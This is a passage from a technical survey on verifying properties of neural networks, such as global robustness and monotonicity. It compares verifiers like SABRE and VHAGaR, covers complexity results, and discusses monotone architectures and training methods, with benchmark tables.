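Wang and colleagues had introduced these lines two years earlier. In the example, l is −0.1 and u is 0.1, so the lines are (d − 0.1)/2 and (d + 0.1)/2. Both ReLU terms of f lie between these lines, which are 0.1 apart, so the terms differ by at most 0.1. The scores then differ by at most 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4. This bound requires no split.

RaVeN also uses information about each copy. If a unit's input is negative in both copies, both outputs are 0 and so is their difference. If it is positive in both, the difference passes through unchanged. RaVeN computes its bounds once, without splitting the problem into cases, so if the bounds exceed the limit, the problem stays unsolved.

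Suresh, Banerjee and Singh, in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* (2024), added splitting for a different hyperproperty. They consider an attacker who looks for a single small change that makes a network misclassify many images at once. Suppose one change fools the network on a first image and another fools it on a second, but no single change fools it on both. A verifier that analyses the images separately finds an attack on each, so it cannot prove that no shared attack exists. RABBit accounts for the shared change by joining one copy of the network per image and splitting on individual ReLU units in the combined network.

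When a verifier splits all the copies together, the cases multiply. If it has time for m cases and there are n copies, it can explore only about the nth root of m cases for each copy. With 10,000 cases and two copies, that is 100 each. Splitting each copy separately would allow 5,000 each, but the bounds would make less use of the connection between the runs. RABBit tries both and passes the results to a final optimisation step.

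### SABRE splits on differences

Fukuda and colleagues argue that for global robustness, a verifier should split on the differences themselves. SABRE starts from RaVeN's bounds and works through a queue of cases:

1. Take a case from the queue and compute bounds on the output difference with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear.
2. If the bounds are within δ, the case is proved.
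3. If not, take the suspicious pair that the linear program returns and run the real network on it. If the outputs differ by more than δ, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If the alarm was false, choose a hidden unit and create two new cases. In one, the unit's input in the first copy is at least as large as in the second copy. In the other, it is at most as large.
5. Continue until the queue is empty, which proves the property.

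Such a split fixes the sign of d at the chosen unit. If d is positive, the output difference lies between 0 and d, which is tighter than RaVeN's band. The worked example used the same kind of split when it ordered the two incomes.

A large network has thousands of units to split on, and trying each would take too long. SABRE estimates how much each split would improve the bound by using the dual of the linear program, a companion problem that expresses the bound as a sum of contributions from individual units. It then picks the unit with the largest estimated improvement.

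SABRE splits on differences but never on whether a unit is active in one copy, so it can run out of useful splits without deciding the problem. For the function f, RaVeN's lines give a bound of 0.4, and fixing the order of the incomes leaves the worst case at 0.4. Both hidden units receive the same difference, so there is no other sign to split on. The proof in the previous subsection succeeded only because it also split at the income of 0.50, where a single unit becomes active. SABRE is therefore incomplete, though it is sound. Fukuda and colleagues accept this because a large network usually offers more differences to split than the time limit allows, and they leave combining the two kinds of split to future work.

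### Results on 817 problems

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems, for networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. The networks were for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and for classifying handwritten digits (MNIST, with a fully connected network F and a convolutional network C), small colour photographs (CIFAR) and traffic signs (GTSRB). SABRE and two comparison methods that split on individual units ran only on the problems that RaVeN had failed to solve.

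| Data set | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Solved by either | Added by splitting individual units (two methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 47% | 12 and 9 |
| MNIST-F | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 54% | 23 and 27 |
| MNIST-C | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 32% | 6 and 8 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 21% | 28 and 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 36% | 24 and 23 |
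| All | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 39% | 93 and 98 |

RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE another 204, for a total of 319, or about 39%. On average, RaVeN used less than a tenth of the time limit, while SABRE used between 20% and 66% of it, depending on the data set. The limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest photographs and traffic signs. For the 498 problems that neither solved, a developer learns nothing about whether the network is robust.

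SABRE's lead has an exception on the CIFAR network. When the two images in a pair could differ by only one brightness level out of 256, SABRE solved 5 problems and each of the other methods solved 16. At three levels SABRE was ahead again, solving 8 problems while the others solved 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on a difference helps little when the differences are already small, and that this network has unusually many ReLU units that could be either active or inactive.

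Fukuda and colleagues could not run RABBit on their problems because it is designed for shared attacks on many images. They instead compared SABRE with a simplified method that borrows RABBit's idea of splitting on individual units. The comparison is fairly good evidence about what to split on, but it doesn't show that SABRE is better than RABBit. In another test, a version of SABRE that chose its differences at random solved 116 problems, more than either method that chose individual units carefully. But most of that lead came from ACAS Xu and MNIST-F, and the random version did much worse than both methods on CIFAR and GTSRB.

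For the digits and the photographs, the input domain X is a small box around one seed image, in which each pixel may differ from the seed by at most 2 to 12 brightness levels out of 256. The two images in a pair may differ from each other by at most 1 to 3 levels. This is still a hyperproperty, since neither image is fixed, but a proof covers only images that look almost exactly like the seed. The developer needs another proof for any image outside the box. The ACAS Xu domains come from the operating ranges in the original benchmark, so those proofs are closer to the usual meaning of "global". The paper doesn't state the output limit δ, so it is hard to judge how strong the proved guarantees are.

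Difference tracking has also helped with the class-based form of global robustness, which applies only where the network is confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents TwoSafe, a verifier that writes the values in both copies, and the difference between them, as linear expressions in the same unknowns, so that whatever the two runs share cancels out. TwoSafe handles networks with 500 ReLU units, compared with up to 15 for the previous verifier for this property, which joined two copies without tracking their differences. Its developers also checked the core of its soundness proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, which reduces the risk of an error in the method.

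### What the complexity results imply

Most of SABRE's problems remained unsolved, and complexity theory gives one reason to expect that no verifier will solve every such problem quickly. Wurm proved in September 2026 that checking monotonicity and checking counterfactual fairness are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Counterfactual fairness requires that swapping the protected attribute not change the decision. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) had already established the monotonicity result for a somewhat broader kind of rule.

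Wurm's proof for monotonicity turns a logical puzzle into a network. Take a formula built from true-or-false variables and ask whether any assignment makes it true, a standard hard problem. Wurm constructs a ReLU network g whose output is 0 everywhere if no such assignment exists. If one does exist, g reaches 1 for some input z. Now add another input t between 0 and 1, and let

M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

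If g is 0 everywhere, then M is 0 everywhere, so it never falls as t rises. If g(z) is a positive number c for some z, then M(z, t) falls from c to 0 as t rises from 0 to c. M is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast method for checking monotonicity in every network would also quickly decide whether each such formula has a solution. A similar construction works for fairness, with t as the protected attribute and 1 − t as its swapped value.

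Ordinary interval verification, which checks whether a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a set, is in the same complexity class, so comparing two runs does not move the problem into a harder one. Mixing "there is" with "for all" does. For example, Wurm shows that it is harder to decide whether there is a patch of pixels that forces the same classification on all images, at least when each pixel in the patch has finitely many possible values.

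Wurm's conclusion that checking monotonicity "costs exactly what robustness certification costs" is true only of the complexity class. Doubling the size of a network doesn't change the class, but it can determine whether a verifier finishes. If 20 units could each be active or inactive, one copy has about a million possible combinations and two copies have about a trillion. This growth limits exact methods even on small networks. In Wang and colleagues' tests of global robustness, exact methods found no answer within 24 hours for a network with 64 hidden units.

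Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to how hard a particular trained network is to verify. The networks in the proof encode logical puzzles, which credit models are not trained to do. Boetius and Leue suggest that trained networks use far fewer combinations of active and inactive units than their size would allow. SABRE's results fit this idea, since it solved fewer problems when more units were undecided. In one experiment with 45 problems, Fukuda and colleagues varied how many of the inputs could change. When an eighth of them could change, an average of 17 of the 2,068 ReLU units in the two copies were undecided, and SABRE solved 41 problems. When all of them could change, 406 units were undecided and it solved 24.

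The result implies that, unless P = NP, no verifier is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Fast verifiers that sometimes fail to answer, such as RaVeN, are still possible. A developer who controls the design or training can also avoid having to check an arbitrary network. For monotonicity, Wurm considers it reasonable to choose an architecture that is monotonic for all parameter values, or to search for violations during training and repair them.

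## Monotonicity: adding counterexamples, penalising violations and proving the result

In 2020, two research groups built systems that look for monotonicity violations during training and end with a guarantee of monotonicity. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, 2020) describes COMET, which adds counterexamples from a solver to the training data and later corrects the network's predictions one by one. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that leaves the training data unchanged. It penalises violations during training and increases the penalty until a solver proves that the network is monotone. A third option is an architecture that is monotone for all parameter values, so it needs neither counterexamples nor a solver. Such architectures have improved considerably since 2020.

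### Retraining on the worst conflicts

COMET starts from an ordinary ReLU network. Suppose the network predicts house prices, and its predictions must never fall as the number of rooms rises. For each house in the training data, a solver changes only the number of rooms and looks for two counterexamples. The first is the version with fewer rooms whose predicted price is furthest above the original's, and the second is the version with more rooms whose predicted price is furthest below it, though either search may find nothing.

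Because the solver works with an exact description of the network, it finds the worst conflict for any training house that has one, whereas a random tester such as NOMOS can miss it. Sivaraman and colleagues always keep one real house in the pair. Searching for both houses at once takes much longer and may return houses unlike any in the data.

The invented houses still need labels. COMET averages the network's predictions for the training house and its two conflicting versions, and labels all three with that average, even though the training house has a known price. In classification tasks, the invented examples take the label of the training example. Both rules are heuristics that push the conflicting outputs closer together. COMET then retrains the network and searches for counterexamples again, for 40 rounds in the main experiments.

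Sivaraman and colleagues tested this on four small data sets: car fuel economy (Auto MPG), Boston house prices, heart disease and personal income (Adult). For each network, they counted the test examples with at least one conflict. The counts are averages over three splits of the data, so some are fractions.

| Data set | Features required to be monotone | Conflicts before retraining | After |
|---|---|---|---|
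| Adult | Hours worked per week | 84 | 0 |
| Adult | Capital gains | 1,903 | 700 |
| Heart disease | Resting blood pressure | 49 | 7 |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure and cholesterol | 60.3 | 40.3 |
| Boston | Crime rate | 19 | 8 |
| Boston | Number of rooms | 8 | 6.3 |
| Auto MPG | Engine displacement | 37 | 10.3 |

Across all 11 combinations of data and features tested, the number of conflicts fell by 62% on average. It reached zero only for hours worked. That zero is stronger evidence than passing a random test, because the solver covered every possible number of hours for each person in the test set. But it rules out only conflicts between a person in the test set and a copy of that person with different hours. Two altered copies of the same person could still conflict with each other, and so could two people outside the test set.

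Retraining also made some predictions more accurate. When predicted house prices had to fall as the crime rate rose, the mean squared error on Boston Housing dropped from 14.37 to 11.66. The errors varied by 2 to 3 points between the three splits, so the size of this gain is uncertain, but the error fell in all six regression comparisons. Accuracy on the two classification tasks barely changed. The gains probably occurred because the true relationships are monotone, so a violation is usually a mistake the network learned from noisy data.

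Fewer violations did not always mean better predictions, though. Sivaraman and colleagues normally kept the retrained network that fitted the training data best. When they instead kept the one with the fewest counterexamples, its corrected predictions on the two regression data sets were worse than the original network's predictions with the same correction.

### A monotone envelope around any network

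Since retraining usually leaves some violations, COMET adds a second step that removes them from the predictions. It replaces each prediction with the most extreme one that conflicts with it. The result is called an envelope, and the upper version is

F(x) is the largest f(z) among all z in X that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others.

The input x is itself a candidate, so F(x) = f(x) if nothing conflicts with it. The lower envelope takes the smallest score among inputs no lower than x.

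To prove that F is monotone, suppose x and y are two inputs that agree on the other features, with x no higher than y in any monotone feature. Every z that is allowed for x is also allowed for y, because z is no higher than x and x is no higher than y. F(y) is therefore a maximum over all the candidates for F(x), and perhaps more, so it cannot be smaller than F(x). The proof uses nothing about f, so it holds for any network, however badly trained.

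The credit score f from the first section rises to 0.50 at an income of 0.50, dips to 0.48 at 0.51 and then rises again. Its upper envelope stays at 0.50 until the score recovers at an income of 0.53. Its lower envelope levels off at a score of 0.48 until an income of 0.51. Both are monotone, but if the bank lends at scores of 0.49 and above, it approves everyone with an income of at least 0.49 under the upper envelope and requires 0.52 under the lower one. Sivaraman and colleagues pick whichever envelope fits the training data better, though a lender would presumably also care about which applicants get a loan.

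With several monotone features, the solver has to search over all of them together. Suppose it searched along each feature separately and took the larger result. For the input (3, 5), it might find scores of 10 at (3, 3) and 9 at (1, 5), giving a corrected score of 10. For (7, 5), it might find 9 at (1, 5) and 8 at (7, 2), giving 9. The corrected score would then fall as the first feature rises from 3 to 7. A joint search avoids this because it includes (3, 3) as a candidate for (7, 5), even though the two points differ in both features.

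On Auto MPG, with a network of three layers of 12 units, correcting a prediction took a few seconds, while finding the worst violating pair anywhere in the domain took 48.29 minutes for a single feature. Correction is faster because one of the two inputs is already fixed, but a bank would have to repeat it for every application. At three seconds each, fewer than 1,000 predictions would use as much solver time as one search of the whole domain. If that search found no violation, it would prove the network monotone in that feature, with no need to check each prediction. The time per prediction also grows with the size of the network.

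The guarantee holds only when the network is used with the solver. If the solver hits a time limit and the bank uses f(x) instead, the proof no longer applies to that decision. Retraining on counterexamples does not contribute to the guarantee, but it makes the corrected predictions more accurate. On Boston Housing, with crime rate as the monotonic feature, retraining reduced the envelope's error from 14.02 to 11.07.

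### Penalising negative slopes until the proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues work with slopes instead of pairs. If the slope of the score with respect to income is nowhere negative in a box of inputs, the score cannot fall as income rises. This turns a question about two runs into a question about single points, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network. The training minimises

ordinary training error + λR(f), where R(f) = the average over x in X of Σ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)².

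Here ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope in feature i, the sum runs over the features that must be monotone, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero where f rises with feature i and largest where it falls most steeply. The exact average over the box is infeasible to compute, so each training step estimates it from 1,024 new points drawn uniformly at random.

Checking slopes at random points finds small dips more easily than comparing random pairs. The dip in f covers 1% of the income range, so about ten of 1,024 random points land in it, whereas only about one of 1,024 random pairs reveals a violation. If the dip were a tenth as wide, the expected counts would be one point in the dip and 0.01 violating pairs. The penalty also needs no labels, because it acts on the slope. However, a low penalty does not rule out dips between the sampled points.

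Liu and colleagues found that training with this penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, so they added a small margin b. Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)², can't be what they intended, because it is constant for all slopes above −b and so gives slightly negative slopes no extra penalty. A penalty of max(0, b − slope)² would push the slopes above b, as their explanation requires.

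After training, a solver computes the smallest slope exactly. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + cⱼ), the slope in feature i is

Σ aⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ,

where zⱼ is 1 if unit j is active and 0 if it is not. The solver chooses x and the values of zⱼ to make this sum as small as possible. To ensure that the two choices match, it must satisfy

lⱼ(1 − zⱼ) ≤ wⱼ·x + cⱼ ≤ uⱼzⱼ,

where lⱼ and uⱼ are the lowest and highest inputs that unit j can receive. Setting zⱼ = 1 forces the unit's input to lie between 0 and uⱼ, and setting zⱼ = 0 forces it to lie between lⱼ and 0. This is a mixed-integer linear program, since x can take any real value in its range but each zⱼ must be 0 or 1.

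If the minimum is at least 0, the network is monotone on the whole box. The solver uses branch and bound and can stop once it proves this, without finding the exact minimum. If the minimum is negative, training starts again with λ ten times as large. For the credit score f, the slope is 1 − 3z₁ + 3z₂. At an income of 0.505, the first unit is active and the second is not, so the solver would return −2 and the network would fail.

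The proof covers the final network and every input in the box. It doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so the penalty only serves to produce a network that can pass the check. The check took less than 4 seconds for networks with 100 hidden units on a computer with 48 cores. The final COMPAS networks predicted reoffending with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for deep lattice networks, an earlier monotone architecture that interpolates between learned values on a grid.

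### Checking a deep network two layers at a time

This method becomes impractical for deep networks. The slope of a deep network contains a product of zⱼ values for every path from the input to the output, and the solver needs a new variable for each product. Three hidden layers of 20 units produce 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 products by Liu and colleagues' formula. They expect current solvers to be unable to solve such a problem within an hour.

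Their shortcut is to divide the network into consecutive pairs of layers and prove that each pair is monotone. If each pair's outputs never fall when its inputs rise, the same is true of the whole network. The solver can check each pair with the method for a single hidden layer.

This test is sound but not complete. Two pairs that both reverse the order would make a monotone network, yet each would fail its own check. Liu and colleagues therefore penalise negative slopes in every pair during training, so that the test can verify the resulting networks. To let the network respond freely to features with no required direction, they constrain only half the units at the end of each pair and cut all connections from the monotone features to the other half.

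Checking single layers would be even simpler, but a layer with ReLU units is monotone in all its inputs only if no negative weight affects its output. Checking layers in pairs allows much more freedom in the weights. In one network that passed, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a monotone feature to the output had a negative product of weights, but the positive paths outweighed them at every input.

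### When plots of single features look fine

Liu and colleagues show that a common check on credit and risk models, plotting one person's score while varying one feature at a time, can miss violations of monotonicity. They trained a network on the COMPAS data with a monotonicity penalty but did not prove it monotone. For one person, the plots for all four features that should raise the risk, including prior convictions and juvenile felonies, looked monotone. But the solver found a second record with lower or equal values in all four features and a higher predicted risk.

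A small example shows how this can happen. Say the risk depends on two counts, each 0 or 1:

| | Second count 0 | Second count 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First count 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| First count 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A person with both counts at 1 has a risk of 0.5. Lowering either count alone reduces the risk to 0.4, as it should, but lowering both raises it to 0.6. The plots don't show this because they only include inputs that differ from this person in one feature.

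Any such joint violation implies a violation in a single feature somewhere. If we move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising one feature at a time, the risk must fall at some step, and here it falls from 0.6 to 0.4 at the first step. A verifier can therefore check each feature separately, as long as it does so at every input in the box. Plots around customers don't cover every input, even if every customer is plotted.

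### Certifying smooth networks

The solvers in COMET and in Liu and colleagues' system rely on the fact that ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. Liu and colleagues also sketch an extension to curved activation functions that bounds their slopes with step functions. Wurm shows that checking monotonicity is harder for sigmoid networks, which helps explain why most checkers either avoid them or give up completeness.

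In *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024) developed LipVor, which is designed for smooth networks, partly for banks. EU rules require a bank's internal risk models to produce "plausible and intuitive" estimates, and Polo-Molina and colleagues think a proof of monotonicity could make ordinary neural networks acceptable as such models.

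LipVor evaluates the slope at a finite set of points and uses a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope is a positive number s at some point and can change by at most L per unit of distance, it must be positive everywhere within a distance of s/L. With s = 0.5 and L = 2, for example, one evaluation covers a ball of radius 0.25. LipVor divides the box into cells, each containing the locations closest to one evaluated point, and checks whether each cell fits inside its point's ball. If a cell doesn't fit, LipVor evaluates the slope at a distant corner of that cell and repeats the check. It stops when the balls cover the box or when it finds a slope below a chosen margin.

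Polo-Molina and colleagues tried this on a network with 10 hidden units that predicts the temperature of a heated rod from position and time. The temperature has to rise with time. They trained the network on about 19 of 30 noisy measurements, with a slope penalty at those training points, but LipVor still found a violation after 22 steps. After 700 steps, it had certified 66.2% of the domain and found 36 counterexamples. They retrained the network with the penalty also applied at the counterexamples, and LipVor then certified the whole domain in 581 steps. The average test error fell slightly, from 0.0166 to 0.0158.

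This combines added data with proof neatly, because the developer uses the counterexamples to decide where to apply the penalty, and the final proof doesn't depend on whether those counterexamples were representative. The second test used a four-input network that rates job candidates. LipVor certified it in 423 steps without any retraining on counterexamples.

Neither network is large, and the method scales poorly with the number of inputs. Polo-Molina and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of steps. With a margin of 0.1 and the slope limit they computed for the job network, this upper limit is about 33,000 steps for four inputs and would be more than 10¹⁶ for 13 inputs, as in COMPAS. Actual runs can be far shorter, as the 423 steps show, but many more inputs would probably make the method impractical.

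### Networks that are monotone by construction

The simplest monotone architecture allows only non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions. Raising an input cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer, so it cannot lower any unit's output, and the same holds in every later layer. To keep the weights non-negative, the developer can train unrestricted parameters and use their squares or absolute values as the weights. The network is then monotone before, during and after training, including any retraining.

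With ReLU units, however, such a network can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases, so it can't represent a credit score that rises quickly at low incomes and levels off at high ones. Sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, solve this problem but are harder to train. They also keep the output within fixed limits, so the network can't continue a trend beyond the range of its data.

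Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, prove that a small change is enough to keep ReLU. Their networks alternate between ReLU, which is flat for negative inputs, and its mirror image min(0, x), which is flat for positive ones. With non-negative weights and four layers, such a network can approximate any monotone function. They also give a layer that needs no restriction on the weights:

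output = W⁺ ReLU(x) + W⁻ ReLU(−x) + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. When x rises, ReLU(−x) falls or stays the same, and multiplying it by a negative weight reverses the direction. Both terms can therefore only rise or stay the same. The sign of each weight decides which version of ReLU it uses, so the developer doesn't have to assign them in advance.

This result weakens one of the main arguments for training first and proving afterwards. Liu and colleagues object that monotone architectures are either too restrictive or too complicated, and the networks they verified, which have thousands of negative paths, lie outside the simplest such architecture. But if a four-layer monotone network can approximate every monotone function, it can approximate the functions those networks compute. Approximation theorems don't guarantee that training will find a good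 network, so the remaining question is how well these architectures perform in practice.

Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, do the same for a different type of network, which has a learned curve on each connection instead of a single weight. Each curve depends on a list of coefficients and always rises if each coefficient is larger than the one before. Their network, MKAN, stores the first coefficient and the logarithm of each step to the next. Every step is then positive whatever values training produces, so every curve rises. A developer can also plot each curve to see how one value affects the next.

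### Does monotonicity cost accuracy?

Requiring monotonicity limits the functions a network can represent, so a monotone network can't fit the training data better than the best unrestricted network of the same kind. If the constraint is wrong for some customers, it will also make predictions for new customers worse. This is a reasonable objection to hard constraints and to retraining until a proof succeeds.

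Published benchmarks mostly compare monotone methods with each other. The results below come from Sartor and colleagues, Krasnov and colleagues, and the two papers from 2020. The COMET figures are for the envelope after retraining, with all monotone features constrained together.

| Method | How it becomes monotone | COMPAS accuracy | Blog Feedback error | Auto MPG error | Heart disease accuracy |
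|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep lattice network | Architecture | 67.9% | 0.161 | 13.34 | 86% |
| COMET | Solver corrects each prediction | – | – | 8.81 | 86% |
| Certified network | Penalty, then proof | 68.8% | 0.158 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Architecture | 69.3% | 0.154 | 10.31 | 89% |
| Sartor and colleagues | Architecture | 69.5% | 0.149 | 7.34 | 94% |
| MKAN | Architecture | 69.6% | 0.154 | 6.7 | 89.6% |

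The newer architectures match or beat both systems from 2020 on every task where they can be compared. Even the plain sigmoid network did slightly better on COMPAS than the certified one. Liu and colleagues had reported only 67.3% for a network with non-negative weights, but that network had the same structure as their own, apparently including ReLU units, which would have limited it to convex functions.

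Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The COMPAS test set in Liu and colleagues' experiments had 1,235 people, so their method's lead of 0.9 percentage points over deep lattice networks amounts to about 11 people. At that sample size, a single accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points. MKAN's error on Auto MPG varied by 4.2 between runs. The table supports the claim that monotone architectures are no worse than the alternatives, but not a ranking of the best ones.

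It also can't show how much the monotonicity constraint itself worsens predictions, because it contains no unrestricted networks. Measuring that requires training the same kind of model with and without the constraint, as Sivaraman and colleagues did. On Auto MPG, adding the envelope to an ordinary network changed its error from 9.33 to between 9.19 and 9.63, depending on the features. On heart disease and income, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places. Retraining on counterexamples before adding the envelope brought the error on both regression tasks below that of the ordinary network.

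The largest direct comparison uses decision trees instead of neural networks. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five public credit data sets. The study compared each constrained model with an unconstrained one that had the same data split, features and tuning options. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. The constraints reduced AUC by between almost nothing and about 2.9%. A 2.9% reduction would take an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.777.

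On large data sets, the loss was typically below 0.2% and often indistinguishable from zero. It was highest, at around 2 to 3%, on smaller data sets where many features had constraints. This is a little surprising, since constraints should help most when there is too little data to learn the true relationship from. Perhaps some of the many constraints don't match the data. Part of the difference may also be chance, since some test sets had as few as 300 loans. Koklev left features unconstrained when the evidence about their direction was mixed, so a bank that constrained them anyway might lose more.

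A monotonicity constraint can greatly reduce error when the true relationship is monotone and the model is very flexible. Krasnov and colleagues trained networks to reproduce random polynomials that rise in every input. With six inputs, the ordinary version of their network had a median squared error of 16,063, and the monotone version had 0.05. The gap reflects how badly this kind of network can overfit more than the usual benefit of monotonicity, but the constraint clearly didn't hurt accuracy in this case.

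Krasnov and colleagues also prove a limit on how much larger a network must be to be monotone. Suppose a smooth network turns each input into N features such that each group of examples lies in its own separate ball. Then a monotone network can produce the same grouping with at most 2N features. They write each non-monotone feature as a rising part plus a falling part, reverse the sign of the falling part, and keep both as separate rising features, which loses no information.

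The theorem covers only the features inside the network, and the step that turns them into a decision can still use them in a non-monotone way. In the researchers' tests of the theorem, that step compared each example with its ten nearest neighbours, which doesn't guarantee the direction of the final decision. If a credit score itself must be monotone and the true relationship is not, it will lose some accuracy compared with an unrestricted score.

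On this evidence, a developer building a new model with well-understood constraints should probably start with a monotone architecture. Verification is more useful when the network already exists or its design can't change. The envelope makes sense for a small existing network that fails verification, if a delay of a few seconds is acceptable.

### Monotonicity in larger systems

The networks that solvers have checked here are small. COMET's had at most 48 hidden units, and the largest that Liu and colleagues trained on Blog Feedback had about 54,000 parameters. Monotone architectures aren't limited to small sizes in this way, because they don't need to be checked by a solver.

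Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use such an architecture to prove that much larger systems are safe. They study systems that change step by step, such as traffic on a road network. Their neural network computes a barrier certificate, a score that is below some threshold for every starting state and above it for every unsafe one. If no step can take the score from below the threshold to above it, the system never reaches an unsafe state.

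Checking this for every state would normally take a number of simulations that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues avoid this by requiring the system to be monotone, so that more traffic now never leads to less traffic later, and by computing the score with a network that is monotone by construction. Within a box of possible traffic states, the state with the most traffic on every road therefore leads to the highest next state, which receives the highest score. If that score is below the threshold, so is the score after every other state in the box, and one simulation is enough to check the whole box.

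They also assume that if a state is unsafe, every state with more traffic is unsafe too. With these assumptions and some mild conditions on how they divide the states into boxes, the number of simulations grows linearly with the number of variables. They certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The architecture guarantees that the score is monotone, but Alavi and colleagues have to assume that the system is monotone, based on physical laws or other knowledge of it. If that assumption is wrong, the safety proof fails.

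Language models are much larger still, and so far researchers have made only parts of them monotone. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) modified T5-small, a text model with about 60 million parameters. They replaced its feed-forward layers, which hold about 24 million of these parameters, with layers that are monotone along chosen directions in the model's internal representation. They left the attention layers, which combine information from different words, unrestricted so that the model could still handle negation.

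The success rate of attacks designed to spoil the model's summaries fell from about 69% to 19%, and the quality of ordinary summaries declined only slightly. These results were measured in tests, not proved. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is monotone. Its attention layers are unrestricted, so the construction doesn't guarantee that a stronger warning in the input leads to a more cautious output.

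## Robustness for every input: exact bounds, sampling and robust training

Although an architecture can guarantee that a credit score never falls as income rises, no useful classifier can guarantee that a small change to its input never alters its decision. Global robustness therefore needs a weaker specification to be provable. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) proposes one and introduces a verifier for it, VHAGaR. The paper also estimates the same quantity by sampling, which allows a direct comparison between a proof and 70,000 tests.

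### Stability above a confidence threshold

As the first section explained, for every classifier that uses at least two classes, a small change can alter the class of some inputs, because they lie at the boundary between classes.

Larger changes, such as blackening a square in the middle of a picture, cause the same difficulty. Two pictures that differ only inside the square become identical once it is black. If the network gave them different labels, blackening the square must change at least one label. A network can therefore be robust to this change on every input only if its decision ignores the pixels in the square.

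Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore require stability only where the network is confident. They define the confidence in a class as its score minus the highest score of any other class. For a threshold δ, the requirement is:

for every image x and every allowed change, if the confidence in class c at x is at least δ, then the changed image is also in class c.

A high δ makes the requirement easy to satisfy, because few images reach that threshold. The informative number is the smallest δ for which the requirement holds, and a lower value means a more robust network.

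For example, suppose the credit-scoring function f from the first section gives the score for "lend", and the score for "refuse" is always 0.49. The confidence in lending is then f(x) − 0.49. If incomes may change by up to 0.01, an applicant with an income of 0.50 and a score of 0.50 can lose the loan, because a rise in income to 0.51 lowers the score to 0.48. Anyone with a score above 0.50 has an income above 0.53, and a change of 0.01 leaves their score above 0.49. The threshold is therefore a confidence of 0.01.

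### How VHAGaR closes in on the threshold

Solvers for mixed-integer programs cannot handle a condition that begins "for every image". VHAGaR instead asks for the most confident decision that an allowed change can overturn:

maximise δ, such that some image x has a confidence of at least δ in class c and some allowed change moves it out of class c.

The answer is the same number, apart from rounding error. The program contains two copies of the network, one for the image and one for the changed image. Each ReLU unit may need a binary variable in each copy, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

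While it runs, the solver keeps a lower and an upper bound on the threshold. The lower bound is the highest confidence among the counterexamples it has found, which are images that an allowed change moves to another class. The upper bound is a confidence level above which it has proved that no allowed change alters the class. The bounds move towards each other until they meet, and if the user stops the solver early, the true threshold still lies between them.

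VHAGaR speeds this up by giving the solver information about what the two copies have in common. If the change blackens one pixel, every first-layer unit that doesn't take that pixel as input has the same value in both copies, so the copies can share its 0-or-1 variable. Before the solver starts, VHAGaR also runs an attack that adjusts up to 10,000 images, with a wide range of confidences, and the changes to them, trying to raise the confidence on the original image while the changed version is still misclassified. This test generation supplies a good first lower bound and helps the solver search, but the guarantee depends on the upper bound, which only the solver can prove.

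In one test, where the change was a black 3 × 3 square, the solver with both additions found the exact threshold, 9% of the network's highest possible confidence, in less than a minute. Without either addition, it had only narrowed the threshold to between 4% and 24% after three hours.

### Results after three hours

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested six networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Each method had up to three hours for each combination of network, type of change and pair of classes. They compared VHAGaR with Marabou, to which they added a search over thresholds, and with two sampling methods that each used 70,000 images. They could not compare it with Wang and colleagues' difference-tracking method because its code was not available.

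The average gap between the bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. No unit is given, but the bounds themselves are reported as percentages of the highest confidence the network can give the class, so the gaps are presumably in percentage points. The figure for Marabou overstates its disadvantage. Its average upper bound is above 100% in every published comparison, but 100% is always a valid upper bound because no image can have a higher confidence. Still, upper bounds above 100% mean that Marabou had typically proved nothing useful about robustness when its time ran out.

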